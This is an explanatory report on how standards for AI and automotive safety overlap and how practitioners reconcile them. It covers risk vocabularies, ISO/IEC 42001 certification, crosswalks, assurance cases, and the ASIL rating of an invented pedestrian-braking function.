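The delay matters because the next edition of IEC 61508 may depend on the series. IEC (2026) closed the final vote on Part 1 of that edition on 13 November and still lists it as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Under a draft scope that BSI posted, the new edition would apply on its own to Class I software, but to Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. If IEC publishes first and keeps this wording, developers of most safety-related neural networks will have to follow TS 22440 before it is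 published.

The draft also cites TS 22440 without a year, so any later revision would change what IEC 61508 requires for Class II software. The final text may be less demanding, because IEC describes the AI change in Part 1 as a clarification of scope.

### Vocabulary and risk management

ISO/IEC 22989 defines the terms used in the other ISO/IEC documents on AI. Some of its definitions are stricter than everyday usage. For example, a system is "autonomous" only if it can change its own goals or the domain it operates in without outside intervention. A robotaxi that completes every trip without a driver but cannot change where it is allowed to drive is therefore automated, not autonomous, although other standards use the word differently. Adopting these definitions does not in itself make a company's products safer, but it reduces misunderstandings between engineers and assessors.

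ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance for organisations that develop or use AI. It applies the process in ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management. An organisation identifies its risks, analyses and evaluates them, decides how to treat them and keeps them under review. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the organisation sets both the objectives and the criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable. The same risk register can therefore include a failure to detect a pedestrian, a late product launch and a lawsuit. Because ISO/IEC 23894 contains only guidance, a company cannot obtain a certificate of conformity to it.

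NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the NIST framework's four functions as govern, map, measure and manage. For the braking network, governing would include deciding who can stop a release. Mapping would establish where the car will drive and whom it could hurt. Measuring would include testing how often the network misses people, perhaps with separate results for children and wheelchair users. Managing would include deciding whether to sell the car and what to do about reported failures.

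The framework lists characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as reliability, safety, security and fairness, but lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. Its closest equivalent to a threshold is the advice to stop development or deployment safely when risks are unacceptable, for example when severe harm is already occurring. The organisation still has to judge whether its risks are unacceptable.

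### ISO/IEC 42001 and what its certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, so an outside body can certify that a company meets them. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The company must assess and treat its AI risks, and assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society. It must also keep records, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company has to justify leaving any of them out. One of these covers verification and validation: the company must document how it will check an AI system and which criteria it will use. It chooses the criteria itself. (EN 18286, the quality-management standard for the EU AI Act, is a separate document.)

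When a carmaker asks whether a supplier's pedestrian detector is safe, the supplier might offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Before awarding one, auditors review the supplier's documents, interview staff and sample records. They may confirm that the supplier set a limit for missed pedestrians, tested the network against it and dealt with any failures. But the standard doesn't set a limit, so one supplier could allow its network to miss 7% of pedestrians and another 15%, and both could be certified if they followed their own procedures. The certificate might not cover the detector, because the company decides which of its activities to include. Buyers can check the scope statement on the certificate.

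The rules for certification bodies also prohibit the claim. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which governs management system certification in general, a company may not put the certification mark on a product or use it in any way that suggests the product itself conforms.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is arguably some evidence of safety, because careful organisations tend to make fewer mistakes. IEC 61508 also relies on good development practice for software, since nobody can calculate how often software mistakes will cause a failure. However, it ties those practices to a particular safety function and requires stricter ones when the function must reduce more risk. An assessor then examines the evidence for that function, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can sample records from several projects without assessing the safety of any of them.

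The certificate is better evidence about how the supplier will behave after the sale, which matters to a carmaker that has to trust the supplier for the life of a vehicle. A certified supplier should have someone responsible for investigating drivers' complaints, and records showing which data and which version of the network were involved. Certifiers normally return every year during a certificate's three-year life, so a supplier that lets these procedures lapse risks losing its certificate.

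Certification of AI products is less developed than certification of AI management systems. SC 42 has published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems. Its guidance on designing assessment schemes for AI systems themselves, ISO/IEC 42007, was still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité. For evidence about the detector, the carmaker has to ask for test results and a safety assessment of the version it is buying, for example against ISO/PAS 8800.

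## How do practitioners reconcile overlapping scopes and vocabularies?

A supplier that must give a carmaker test results and a safety assessment for its pedestrian detector will probably work from several standards at once. These standards can conflict in four ways, and fixing one kind of conflict often doesn't help with the others.

Two standards can cover the same component, as ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 do when a detector overlooks skateboarders. The supplier can usually do the work once and use it for both, so a known overlap does little harm. Identifying overlaps takes some care, because scopes that look alike may differ. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. It falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not under ISO 21448, which applies only where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings.

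One word can have two meanings. This is harder to spot, because two engineers can agree on a sentence and then do different things.

Two requirements can contradict each other. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed a legal-technology start-up that struggled to reconcile logging rules with professional secrecy laws, which vary between EU countries. A carmaker would face a similar conflict if a safety standard required it to keep every image in which the network missed a person, and a privacy law required it to delete pictures of identifiable people. The carmaker would have to change the design, for example by blurring faces before storage, or ask the body responsible for one of the rules for an exception, because a shared glossary would not remove the conflict.

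Some rules appear to contradict each other because practitioners are unsure what conditions would let them comply with both. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) reports a complaint of this kind from an association of small digital companies. Its members may have to test AI systems for bias, which can require data on people's ethnicity or health, but EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows an exception where the data are strictly necessary and the company applies safeguards. The companies therefore had a legal way to use the data but did not know which safeguards would be enough.

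Finally, one document can change before another that depends on it. ISO had to describe how ISO/PAS 8800 relates to ISO/TS 5083 while the latter was still a draft. Researchers also lose track of editions. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) cites ISO/PAS 21448, which ISO withdrew in 2022. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists ISO/TR 4804 as current more than a year after ISO replaced it. A supplier that made the same mistake could spend months working to an outdated document.

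### Risk, validation and robustness

ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that ...", which concerns people who might get hurt. ISO 31000, and therefore ISO/IEC 23894, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which concerns whatever the organisation wants to achieve.

A company that keeps a single risk register can easily mix the ISO 31000 and Guide 51 senses of risk. Suppose it records that the network may miss people in fog and that the resulting claims could cost €2 million a year. It then buys insurance and marks the risk as treated. ISO 31000 accepts sharing a loss with an insurer as a way to treat a risk, but under Guide 51 the risk is unchanged because the car is just as likely to hit a pedestrian. ISO 31000 also allows an organisation to take more risk in pursuit of an opportunity, which would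 be alarming in a hazard analysis.

The EU AI Act defines risk in almost the same words as Guide 51. The European Commission's research centre, the JRC, objects that existing international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations that use AI, whereas standards for the Act must address risks to individuals. A company could therefore follow ISO/IEC 23894 carefully and still not assess the risks to individuals that the Act covers.

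"Validation" causes a different mistake. ISO 9000, the vocabulary for quality management, defines it as confirming that "the requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled". Machine-learning engineers use the word for a much narrower step during development. ISO/IEC 22989 defines validation data as "data used to compare the performance of different candidate models". Under the EU AI Act, validation data are used for evaluating a trained system and for "tuning its non-learnable parameters and its learning process". Non-learnable parameters are settings that developers choose, such as how long to train.

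Suppose an engineer reports that a detector "passed validation on 1,000 pedestrians", and a safety manager files the report as evidence that the detector is fit for the road. The team used those same images to pick the detector, so its score is inflated. In an invented example, 20 candidate versions each miss 8% of pedestrians in the long run, with independent errors. On 1,000 pedestrians, the best version will typically appear to miss about 6.4% by luck alone. That would satisfy the 7% limit in SMIRK, the open demonstrator, although none of the versions meets it in the long run. The Act has a separate term, "testing data", for the data used in the independent evaluation that should follow.

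"Validation" also has other meanings. *Towards regulatory compliant lifecycle for AI-based medical devices in EU* (Granlund, Stirbu and Mikkonen, 2024) describes validation of medical software as acceptance tests and clinical trial reports. ISO/PAS 8800 has one subclause on validating datasets and another on validating the safety of the whole AI system.

The meaning of "robustness" depends on what the system has to withstand. ISO/IEC 22989 defines it as the "ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". No detector can do that, so someone has to specify the circumstances. An older definition from software engineering refers to "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". The EU AI Act requires resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. In ISO/IEC TR 5469, robustness concerns whether a small change to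 an image can change the result, which is also what many machine-learning researchers mean by the term.

A supplier might alter a few pixels in each test image, find that the detections hardly change, and call the detector robust. The carmaker could take this to mean that the detector also works in fog, in low sun and with a dirty lens, which nobody tested. Their contract could avoid the word "robust" by listing those conditions and setting a maximum miss rate for each.

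Legal definitions also differ. BMW told Hacker and colleagues that "safety component" has a broader meaning in the AI Act than in vehicle approval law, so the Act may cover more parts of a car. BMW also noted that the Act and data protection law define "biometric data" differently. The term "AI safety" is loosely defined too. The developers interviewed for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) each took it to mean technical failures familiar from their own products.

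Reconciling these differences takes more than good editing. In a doctoral thesis, Gornet argues that even seemingly technical definitions in standards contain value judgements, and that standards bodies avoid hard choices by keeping their texts at a high level. The two meanings of risk support the first point, because choosing between them determines whose losses count.

### Precedence rules

The simplest way to handle conflicting definitions is to decide in advance which one takes precedence. ISO/PAS 8800 does this by taking its AI terms from ISO/IEC 22989 "unless in conflict with safety-specific definitions".

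A company can apply the same idea to a whole project:

1. List the terms that appear in its requirements, contracts and test reports.
2. Look up each term in every document that applies to the product.
3. Where the definitions differ, use the rule to choose one meaning for the plain word.
4. Give the other meaning a name of its own.
5. Require suppliers to use the resulting glossary.

Under the rule in ISO/PAS 8800, "validation" would keep its safety meaning, and the images used to choose between models could be called the "tuning set". Without the fifth step, the old ambiguity will return with the supplier's first test report.

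The rule works only if somebody notices a conflict, and it can be unclear which definition is the safety-specific one. ISO describes safety-related properties as a subset of the AI properties in ISO/IEC 22989, so robustness can be both an AI term and a safety term, and two readers might apply the rule differently. When a company reports to a regulator under the AI Act, "validation data" has the Act's meaning, even if the project's glossary defines it differently. Choosing a definition also doesn't resolve requirements that contradict each other or show that a cited document has a new edition.

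### Dividing the system

When scopes overlap, engineers can divide the product so that one standard applies to each part. They draw the architecture, list the components and assign each one to a standard, usually according to its technology or the kind of failure that matters most. They then specify what each component must deliver to the next and make someone responsible for the whole product. Carmakers can separate trained models from ordinary code this way.

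Practitioners can also use different standards for different tasks. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* keeps the usual split between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It adds IEEE 2846 for an automated vehicle's assumptions about other road users, ISO 34502 for tests based on traffic scenarios, and UL 4600 for the overall safety case.

The weak points are the boundaries between parts. For example, the code that prepares the camera image might compress it exactly as specified, while the detector meets its own specification on uncompressed images. Each part passes, but together they may miss a child in dark clothing because compression has removed the faint outline.

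Standards can also leave a safety target undefined. ISO/PAS 8800 relies on other standards, such as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, for hazard analysis. Werling and colleagues at BMW found that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. They say the older standards do not provide this breakdown for a car that drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. A supplier could follow ISO/PAS 8800 in full without anyone having established how often its AI component may fail.

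### Gap analysis

A gap analysis compares an existing standard with a product it was not written for. The team decides whether each requirement applies as written, applies with changes, or does not apply. When a requirement does not apply, the team identifies what it was meant to achieve and looks for another way to achieve it. The team then lists any hazards that no requirement addresses.

For example, a standard may require a second engineer to review the source code to catch mistakes that tests miss. Reviewing the few hundred lines that define a neural network would reveal little about how it recognises people, so the team might have a second person check a sample of the image labels instead. The team should record why the label check is an adequate substitute, because an assessor will want to know.

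ISO/PAS 8800 includes an annex that analyzes the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning. Such analyses can lead to new requirements. For example, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* uses earlier work on the gaps in ISO 26262 to justify requiring developers to declare how well a trained model's predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, and requiring the system to reject inputs unlike those in the training data.

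Granlund and colleagues start from an AI standard, ISO/IEC 5338, which covers the life cycle of AI systems in general, and add the activities that European medical device law requires. They based their proposed model on a process that the Finnish company Solita used for one of its own medical products. They do not test whether it produces safer devices or faster approvals than other processes.

The document a team starts with shapes the result. A team that starts with ISO 26262 will look hard for substitutes for code reviews, but it may overlook a hazard that has no counterpart in conventional software. A team with a deadline may also be tempted to mark requirements "not applicable" to save time. The analysis covers particular editions, so the team has to repeat at least part of it when either document changes.

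### Crosswalks

A crosswalk is a table that maps the requirements of one document to those of another. Many crosswalks show only that two items are related. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), a report for NIST, points out that readers still have to study both documents to find out how the items are related. The report's method, known as NIST IR 8477, was designed for cybersecurity and privacy but should work for other subjects.

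Practitioners making a crosswalk first write down who will use it and why, which kinds of item they will compare and in which direction, and how complete the result must be. They then choose a style of relationship and try it on a sample, which other experts review before the main work begins. For each pair of items, they record the relationship and their reasons.

One style borrows five relationships from set theory. These invented examples show what they mean for a company that has already met requirement A:

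| Relationship of A to B | Requirement A | Requirement B | Work left for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Record the version of every training dataset | Keep version numbers for all training data | None |
| Subset of | Test detection at night | Test detection by day and at night | Daytime tests |
| Superset of | Analyse hazards in driving and in servicing | Analyse hazards in driving | None |
| Intersects with | Test detection at night and in rain | Test detection in rain and in snow | Tests in snow |
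| No relationship | Encrypt software updates | Train the safety manager | All of it |

How two requirements relate can depend on what the experts compare. NIST's method lets them compare wording (syntactic), meaning (semantic) or the results of carrying out the requirements (functional). Scarfone and colleagues give an example from two NIST frameworks, whose requirements on digital identities are nearly identical, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The two only intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if both frameworks use the two nouns for the same people. If every user is an individual but some individuals are not users, the requirement that refers to users is a subset of the other.

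The five relationships cannot show that two requirements contradict each other. If one standard requires a company to keep images for five years and another requires it to delete them after one, a mapper would probably record the two requirements as intersecting, because both concern image storage. NIST's alternative style, supportive relationship mapping, labels this case "contrary". It can also show that one item is an example of another, an integral part of it or a prerequisite for it. A company looking for contradictions should use that style or add its own column.

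Crosswalks invite another mistake when people join them together. Suppose a company has one crosswalk from standard A to standard B, and another from B to C. It might assume that if A overlaps B and B overlaps C, then A overlaps C. A small counterexample disproves this:

- A requires label checks and night tests.
- B requires night tests and rain tests.
- C requires rain tests and a log of drivers' complaints.

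Suppose standard A contains items 1 and 2, standard B contains items 2 and 3, and standard C contains items 3 and 4. A overlaps with B, and B overlaps with C, but A and C have no items in common, so a company that had met A would have done no work towards C.

Other combinations do allow a conclusion, as long as both crosswalks compare the items in the same way:

| A to B | B to C | What follows for A and C |
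|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any relationship | A has the same relationship to C as B does |
| Subset | Subset | A is a subset of C |
| Subset | No relationship | A and C have no relationship |
| Superset | Intersects | A and C overlap, and A may contain all of C |
| Subset | Superset | Nothing certain |
| Intersects | Intersects | Nothing certain |

The combination of subset and superset is likely to mislead companies, because it arises when a company maps two detailed standards to one general framework. Suppose the framework requires the company to manage data quality. One standard requires accurate labels, and the other requires a record of where the images came from. Both requirements fall under the framework's general item, but meeting one does not help meet the other. Scarfone and colleagues similarly warn that, in supportive relationships, the way A supports B may differ from the way B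 supports C, so users need to check the purpose of each mapping.

Crosswalks can also help a company estimate how much work several standards will require. Suppose, with invented figures, that three standards contain 40, 30 and 20 requirements. The first and second share 12, the first and third share 8, the second and third share 5, and 3 of these shared requirements appear in all three. The number of distinct requirements is:

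40 + 30 + 20 − 12 − 8 − 5 + 3 = 68

Adding the first three numbers counts every shared requirement more than once, so subtracting the next three removes the duplicates. Requirements in all three standards have then been counted three times and subtracted three times, so the final 3 must be added to include them. Of the 68 requirements, 49 appear in only one standard, 16 in exactly two and 3 in all three. A company that handled the standards separately would work through 90 items, 22 more than necessary.

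This sum counts every match equally, whether full or partial. If six of the matches between the first two standards were only partial, and the third standard contained none of the six, the company would have 74 different requirements to meet, though some of its evidence would still support two requirements at once.

Counting requirements is a poor way to estimate the effort of meeting them. N26, a bank, told Hacker and colleagues that the AI Act's conformity assessment overlapped by "more or less 90%" with one part of Germany's rules on risk management in banks. That was one company's impression, and even if the figure is right, the remaining 10% could take more work than the rest.

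Crosswalks depend on their makers' judgement, and two experts may classify the same pair differently. A crosswalk also goes out of date when either document does. But crosswalks are well suited to comparing two editions of one standard. When ISO publishes the successors to ISO/PAS 8800, a supplier could use a crosswalk to see which requirements have stayed the same and which of its analyses it needs to redo.

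### One management system

A company that has to meet several management-system standards can combine them. ISO makes this easier by giving such standards the same main headings, including leadership, planning, operation and improvement. ISO 9001 for quality, ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI all use these headings.

The company first collects everything the standards require under each heading. It writes one procedure for each shared activity, such as internal audits or document control. It then adds the parts that only one standard requires, such as ISO/IEC 42001's assessment of how an AI system could affect people. A table shows auditors which procedure meets which clause.

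If a driver reports that the car ignored a skateboarder, a single procedure can send the report to the safety engineers, the quality department and the people responsible for the training data. With three separate systems, each department might assume that another was investigating. SAP told Hacker and colleagues that legal reporting duties also overlap. The AI Act, the Data Act and EU cybersecurity law all contain such duties, and in many cases a company would probably be reporting the same incident more than once.

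Companies in regulated industries seem to prefer this approach. N26 wanted the AI Act's extra requirements as an amendment to the banking rules it already followed. Tiplu, a medical software company, wanted the body that already assesses its devices to add the AI questions to its checklist. Manufacturers interviewed by Kilian and colleagues expected AI standards to fit closely with ISO 9001 and ISO 31000, although integrating them would require extensive process changes and more staff training.

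Shared headings can hide the standards' different aims. The two meanings of risk are most likely to be confused in a combined risk register, so it needs separate columns for harm to people and loss to the company. A weakness in a shared procedure also affects every certificate that relies on it. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on missed pedestrians, and combining the standards does not add one.

### Assurance cases

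To build an assurance case, practitioners start from the product and work out what would justify calling it safe, so they can draw on several standards in one argument. ISO/PAS 8800 relies on this method. AI has so many uses in vehicles, and changes so fast, that ISO considered it impossible to give detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptable. The document therefore sets out principles for building an assurance argument for each project.

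The basic form has claims, arguments and evidence. For the braking function, the main claim could be that it is acceptably safe on the roads for which its makers designed it. The team breaks this into smaller claims:

- Broken parts and faults in ordinary code rarely disable the brakes or trigger them by mistake (ISO 26262).
- The detector's errors are rare enough, and seldom occur in several images in a row (ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800).
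- An intruder cannot easily alter the software (ISO/SAE 21434).
- The company finds and corrects problems after the sale (several of these standards).

Evidence for the second claim could include the miss rate on images that the team did not use during development. In the argument, the team explains why that rate supports the claim. They have to show, for instance, that the test images resemble the roads where customers will drive. Otherwise, a low miss rate on images of sunny suburbs might appear to support a claim about motorways in winter.

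Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way to draw such a case. Rectangles contain the claims, called goals. Parallelograms contain strategies, the reasoning that divides a goal into smaller ones. Circles contain the evidence, called solutions. Other symbols record context and assumptions, such as the maximum speed at which the function operates. A reader can follow the lines down from the main goal to find any branch that ends without evidence.

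A GSN diagram can look complete even when the evidence is poor. Chen and colleagues note that GSN helps people present an argument but gives limited guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. Developers sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made. The same objections apply to claims, arguments and evidence written in plain text. One response, Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, requires developers to look for "defeaters", or reasons the argument might be wrong. They must answer each defeater or openly accept the remaining doubt.

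Researchers at the University of York developed a more detailed method for trained models, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). It has six stages:

1. Define what the model does, where it will operate and which safety requirements the wider system places on it.
2. Turn those requirements into measurable ones for the model, such as a maximum miss rate at a given distance.
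3. Specify and collect the data, and show that they are suitable.
4. Train the model, and justify the choice of design and settings.
5. Test the finished model on data kept apart from its development.
6. Integrate it into the product, test the combination and plan how to monitor it in use.

At each stage of AMLAS, developers complete a GSN template with their own claims and evidence, and they return to an earlier stage if the evidence falls short. SMIRK's developers followed AMLAS and the process in ISO 21448 when they wrote SMIRK's safety case. AMLAS avoids one of the vocabulary problems by using the terms "development data", "internal test data" and "verification data" and leaving out "validation data".

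Chen and colleagues identify three limits of AMLAS. Good evidence about data and robustness takes a lot of work to produce, most of the method is manual, and it concentrates on development, so it does not fully cover a model that continues to learn in use. AMLAS also begins with safety requirements from the wider system. Its second stage cannot start if nobody has worked out how often the detector may fail, the same gap that BMW's engineers objected to in ISO/PAS 8800.

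A shared assurance case saves work because one test can support claims under several standards. The team can label each piece of evidence with the clauses and editions it applies to, which also shows what to recheck when an edition changes. But if many claims rely on the same test, a flaw in it weakens them all. The case may also need different evidence in different countries. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) finds it hard to make one template serve several legal systems, because regulators emphasise different aspects of safety and expect different levels of proof. It proposes modules that developers can switch on for a particular country. Developers of frontier AI have also begun to write safety cases, for systems whose uses are much less settled.

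An assurance case is the best place to combine the other methods. A glossary can define its terms, a division of the system can supply the branches of its argument, and a crosswalk can show where the same evidence applies to more than one standard. Unlike the other methods, an assurance case also requires someone to explain why the combined evidence is enough. Its quality depends heavily on reviewers who are willing to disagree with the people who built the product.

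### What practitioners report

Few studies have asked practitioners how they do this work, and the samples are small:

| Study | Participants | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Kilian and colleagues | 23 European organisations | Uncertainty about where scopes end and what evidence is acceptable |
| Hacker and colleagues | 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 stakeholders | Duplicate documentation and conflicting definitions |
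| Lai and colleagues | 10 interviews and 15 survey responses | Often no structured way to pass rule changes on to projects |
| *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* | 19 interviews | Preference for reviews and other qualitative checks over numerical scores |

In the interviews by Kilian and colleagues, uncertainty about scope grew when a product combined several kinds of AI. A healthcare company knew that its imaging tools fell under medical device law, but was less sure after it added language processing. A manufacturer could document how it had developed its AI but did not know which ways of validating its performance would be accepted. Larger healthcare companies coped better because they could build on their experience with device regulation.

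The companies that Hacker and colleagues interviewed found even keeping documents up to date a burden. Jungheinrich, which makes forklift trucks, expected to maintain 20 to 50 documents and did not yet know how it would handle changes. Some participants wanted an official map of how the EU's digital laws relate to each other, which would save each company from making its own crosswalk.

*From Obligation to Specification* (Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues, 2026) studied how organisations turn the AI Act into requirements that engineers can test. Although participants considered the Act highly relevant, many organisations lacked a systematic way to record their obligations, update projects when the rules changed and trace each requirement to its evidence. Without one, a compliance officer may know about a new edition of a standard months before the engineers do. A literature review, *The Challenges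 of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors* (2026), associates conflicting or changing standards with delays and inconsistent efforts to reduce risk.

In 2008, Törner and Öhman interviewed ten engineers at three Swedish automotive companies and concluded that the industry needed assurance cases. Nine practitioners interviewed for a 2018 study reported that large cases, scarce expertise and poor tools caused difficulties, and that it was hard to judge how much confidence a case deserved. The 19 participants in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) relied mainly on peer review, checklists and the search for counterarguments, and had doubts about methods that express confidence as a number.

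These studies are better evidence that the problems exist than of how common they are. Lai and colleagues recruited their interviewees through their own network, mostly in Germany, and half of them were academics. The two larger studies of the AI Act are not independent, because Kilian co-wrote both. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association, which supported the second study. Companies preparing for a new law also have a reason to stress its burdens. Still, the complaints about duplicate documents and unclear definitions are specific enough to check against the texts, and they come from varied companies, including a bank, a carmaker and a medical software firm.

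None of the studies compares the methods, for example by giving two teams the same product and standards and counting the conflicts each team misses. Such a comparison would be especially useful now that companies are considering language models for this work. Participants in the study by Lai and colleagues thought such tools were promising for matching legal duties to requirements, checking coverage and organising evidence, but they had strong concerns about full automation and wanted safeguards.

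## How do car makers combine the standards for AI in vehicles?

Engineers who prepare an assurance case for pedestrian braking work mainly from three documents. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, and ISO/PAS 8800 tailors or extends both standards for AI.

### What each document covers

Under ISO 26262, a team first describes the function it is building, called the item. It then works out what harm could follow if the electronics or software departed from that description, whether through a random hardware failure, such as a dead memory cell, or a systematic fault, such as a programming mistake. The standard assumes that the description itself is safe. Werling and colleagues at BMW give the example of an automated car whose description doesn't require it to slow for bad road surfaces. Hitting a pothole at full speed is then not a malfunction, so the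 analysis will produce no safeguard against it. A third edition of the standard is in development. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* lists one part as a working draft, and the consultancy Omnex expects publication in the second quarter of 2028 (*Automotive Standards Update*, 2026).

ISO 21448 asks teams to examine a function's description as well as the limits of its sensors and algorithms. They look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that turn a weakness into dangerous behaviour, and they decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists several principles for that decision. A manufacturer might have to show that the new function is at least as safe as what it replaces, or that its benefits outweigh any new risks.

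The relationships between ISO/PAS 8800 and its neighbours appear in a table in ISO's introduction to the document. They have practical consequences for the braking function:

| Document | How ISO/PAS 8800 relates to it | Consequence for pedestrian braking |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Tailors or extends it for AI elements | The usual process still applies to everything except the AI |
| ISO 21448 | Tailors or extends it for AI elements | The team traces missed pedestrians to causes in the data or the training |
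| ISO/IEC 22989 | Takes AI terms from it, unless they conflict with safety terms | The project glossary has a default |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Adapts its material on safety properties, testing, AI development frameworks and redundancy | The team does not have to assign a usage level or technology class |
| ISO/TS 5083 | An annex there applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving | Relevant only if the car drives itself |

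ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some AI that ISO 21448 does not, such as the engine controller mentioned earlier. A controller trained to save fuel might make the engine surge at an altitude missing from its training data. Nothing has broken, so the case fits ISO 26262 poorly, and ISO 21448 does not apply because the controller does not need to perceive its surroundings. Of the three documents, only ISO/PAS 8800 directly addresses this kind of error.

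ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards, so a supplier cannot use it to determine how dangerous it is for a system to miss a pedestrian. It also gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, according to ISO, so it offers little help to a carmaker whose engineers use a language model to write brake software.

### Layers, life cycle and gaps

The AI standards and the car standards divide a product into different layers, so ISO/PAS 8800 maps one set of layers to the other. In the braking example, the item is the whole function, from camera to brakes. The item contains an AI system, which turns images into a list of pedestrians. The AI system contains AI components, including the AI model, which is the trained network with its weights, and the code that rescales each image. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, a study by the Swedish research institute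 RISE, explains that ISO/PAS 8800 governs the AI system as a whole and the model inside it, while ISO 26262 governs the item as a whole and its remaining parts.

The life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800 is an extra loop inside the one in ISO 26262. Vehicle engineers break down the safety requirements and allocate some of them to the AI system. The AI team turns these into requirements for the data and the model. It links each AI safety requirement to its data requirements in both directions, so that anyone can trace a bad result back to the images behind it. The team trains and tests the model, then checks it again inside the larger system.

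If the model cannot meet a requirement, perhaps because too few suitable images exist, the AI team goes back to the vehicle engineers, who can add another sensor or restrict where the function operates. After the sale, the manufacturer monitors the function and must approve any modified AI system again before releasing it.

ISO 26262 requires engineers to verify every software unit, the smallest piece of code that they test separately. This requirement is difficult to apply to machine learning because a unit of a neural network could be one layer or the entire model. Testing a single layer reveals little about whether the network recognises people, and testing only the whole network makes the unit test the same as the system test. ISO/PAS 8800 includes a gap analysis of ISO 26262 and an annex on identifying units in AI systems. It also has a clause on confidence in AI development frameworks,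 the software libraries that engineers use to train models, since a fault in one of them could affect every network trained with it.

### Rating the braking function

For each hazard, an ISO 26262 team rates severity, exposure and controllability. Abbaspour and colleagues set out the classes:

| Scale | Classes |
|---|---|
| Severity | S1: light or moderate injuries. S2: severe injuries, survival probable. S3: survival uncertain |
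| Exposure to the situation | E1: very low probability. E2: low. E3: medium. E4: high |
| Controllability | C1: simple to control. C2: normally controllable. C3: difficult or impossible to control |

The combination gives an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. Higher levels require more rigorous development and more independent checks. The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the three class numbers gives the same results: 7 is ASIL A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. Lower totals are labeled QM, for quality management, which means that ordinary quality procedures are enough.

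These are invented ratings for two malfunctions of the braking function in town:

| Malfunction | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car does not brake when a pedestrian steps out | S3 | E2 | C2 | 7 | ASIL A |
| The car brakes hard for nothing, with another car close behind | S2 | E4 | C3 | 9 | ASIL C |

Ghost braking gets the higher level because cars follow each other closely on almost every trip and the driver behind has little time to react. These ratings depend on judgement. If another team decided that pedestrians step out rarely enough to rate the exposure E1, the sum would fall to 6 and the hazard of missing a pedestrian would be rated QM.

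The team then decides which parts must meet each level. If the network could trigger the brakes on its own, it would have to meet ASIL C for ghost braking, which is hard to demonstrate for a trained model. The team could instead write a short conventional program that allows hard braking only if the radar also detects an object in the same place, and develop that program to ASIL C.

A safeguard of this kind relieves the network of its safety requirements only if it catches every dangerous failure. This one would miss some, because a life-size photograph of a person on a metal sign could fool the camera, and the radar would confirm that something was there. The network must therefore still meet some safety requirements for avoiding false alarms.

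The ISO 21448 analysis covers the same hazards when nothing has broken. The team does not use exposure in the initial screening. Severity and controllability are both above zero, so the team has to set an acceptance criterion. Suppose it accepts one unnecessary hard braking per million hours, and the radar wrongly confirms one in every 1,000 false alarms from the camera. The camera system may then raise at most one false alarm per 1,000 hours, or one in 36 million images at ten images a second. This figure becomes a safety requirement for the AI system, and the work under ISO/PAS 8800 can start.

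The radar check also makes the function miss more pedestrians. Suppose the network misses 7% of pedestrians, the limit in the SMIRK demonstrator, and the radar fails to confirm 3% of the pedestrians it should. If those errors are independent, the function misses 1 − (0.93 × 0.97), or about 9.8%, of pedestrians. The team has to check both hazards every time it changes the design.

| Part or task | Main document | What the team might have to show |
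|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis for the whole car | ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | It has rated both hazards and set an acceptance criterion |
| Camera, radar and processor hardware | ISO 26262 | The car detects a frozen image and warns the driver |
| Code that rescales images | ISO 26262 | The code meets its specification |
| Trained network | ISO/PAS 8800 | False alarms and misses stay within their limits |
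| Training and test images | ISO/PAS 8800 | They include people in dark clothing, at night and in rain |
| Radar check and brake controller | ISO 26262 | Their development meets ASIL C |
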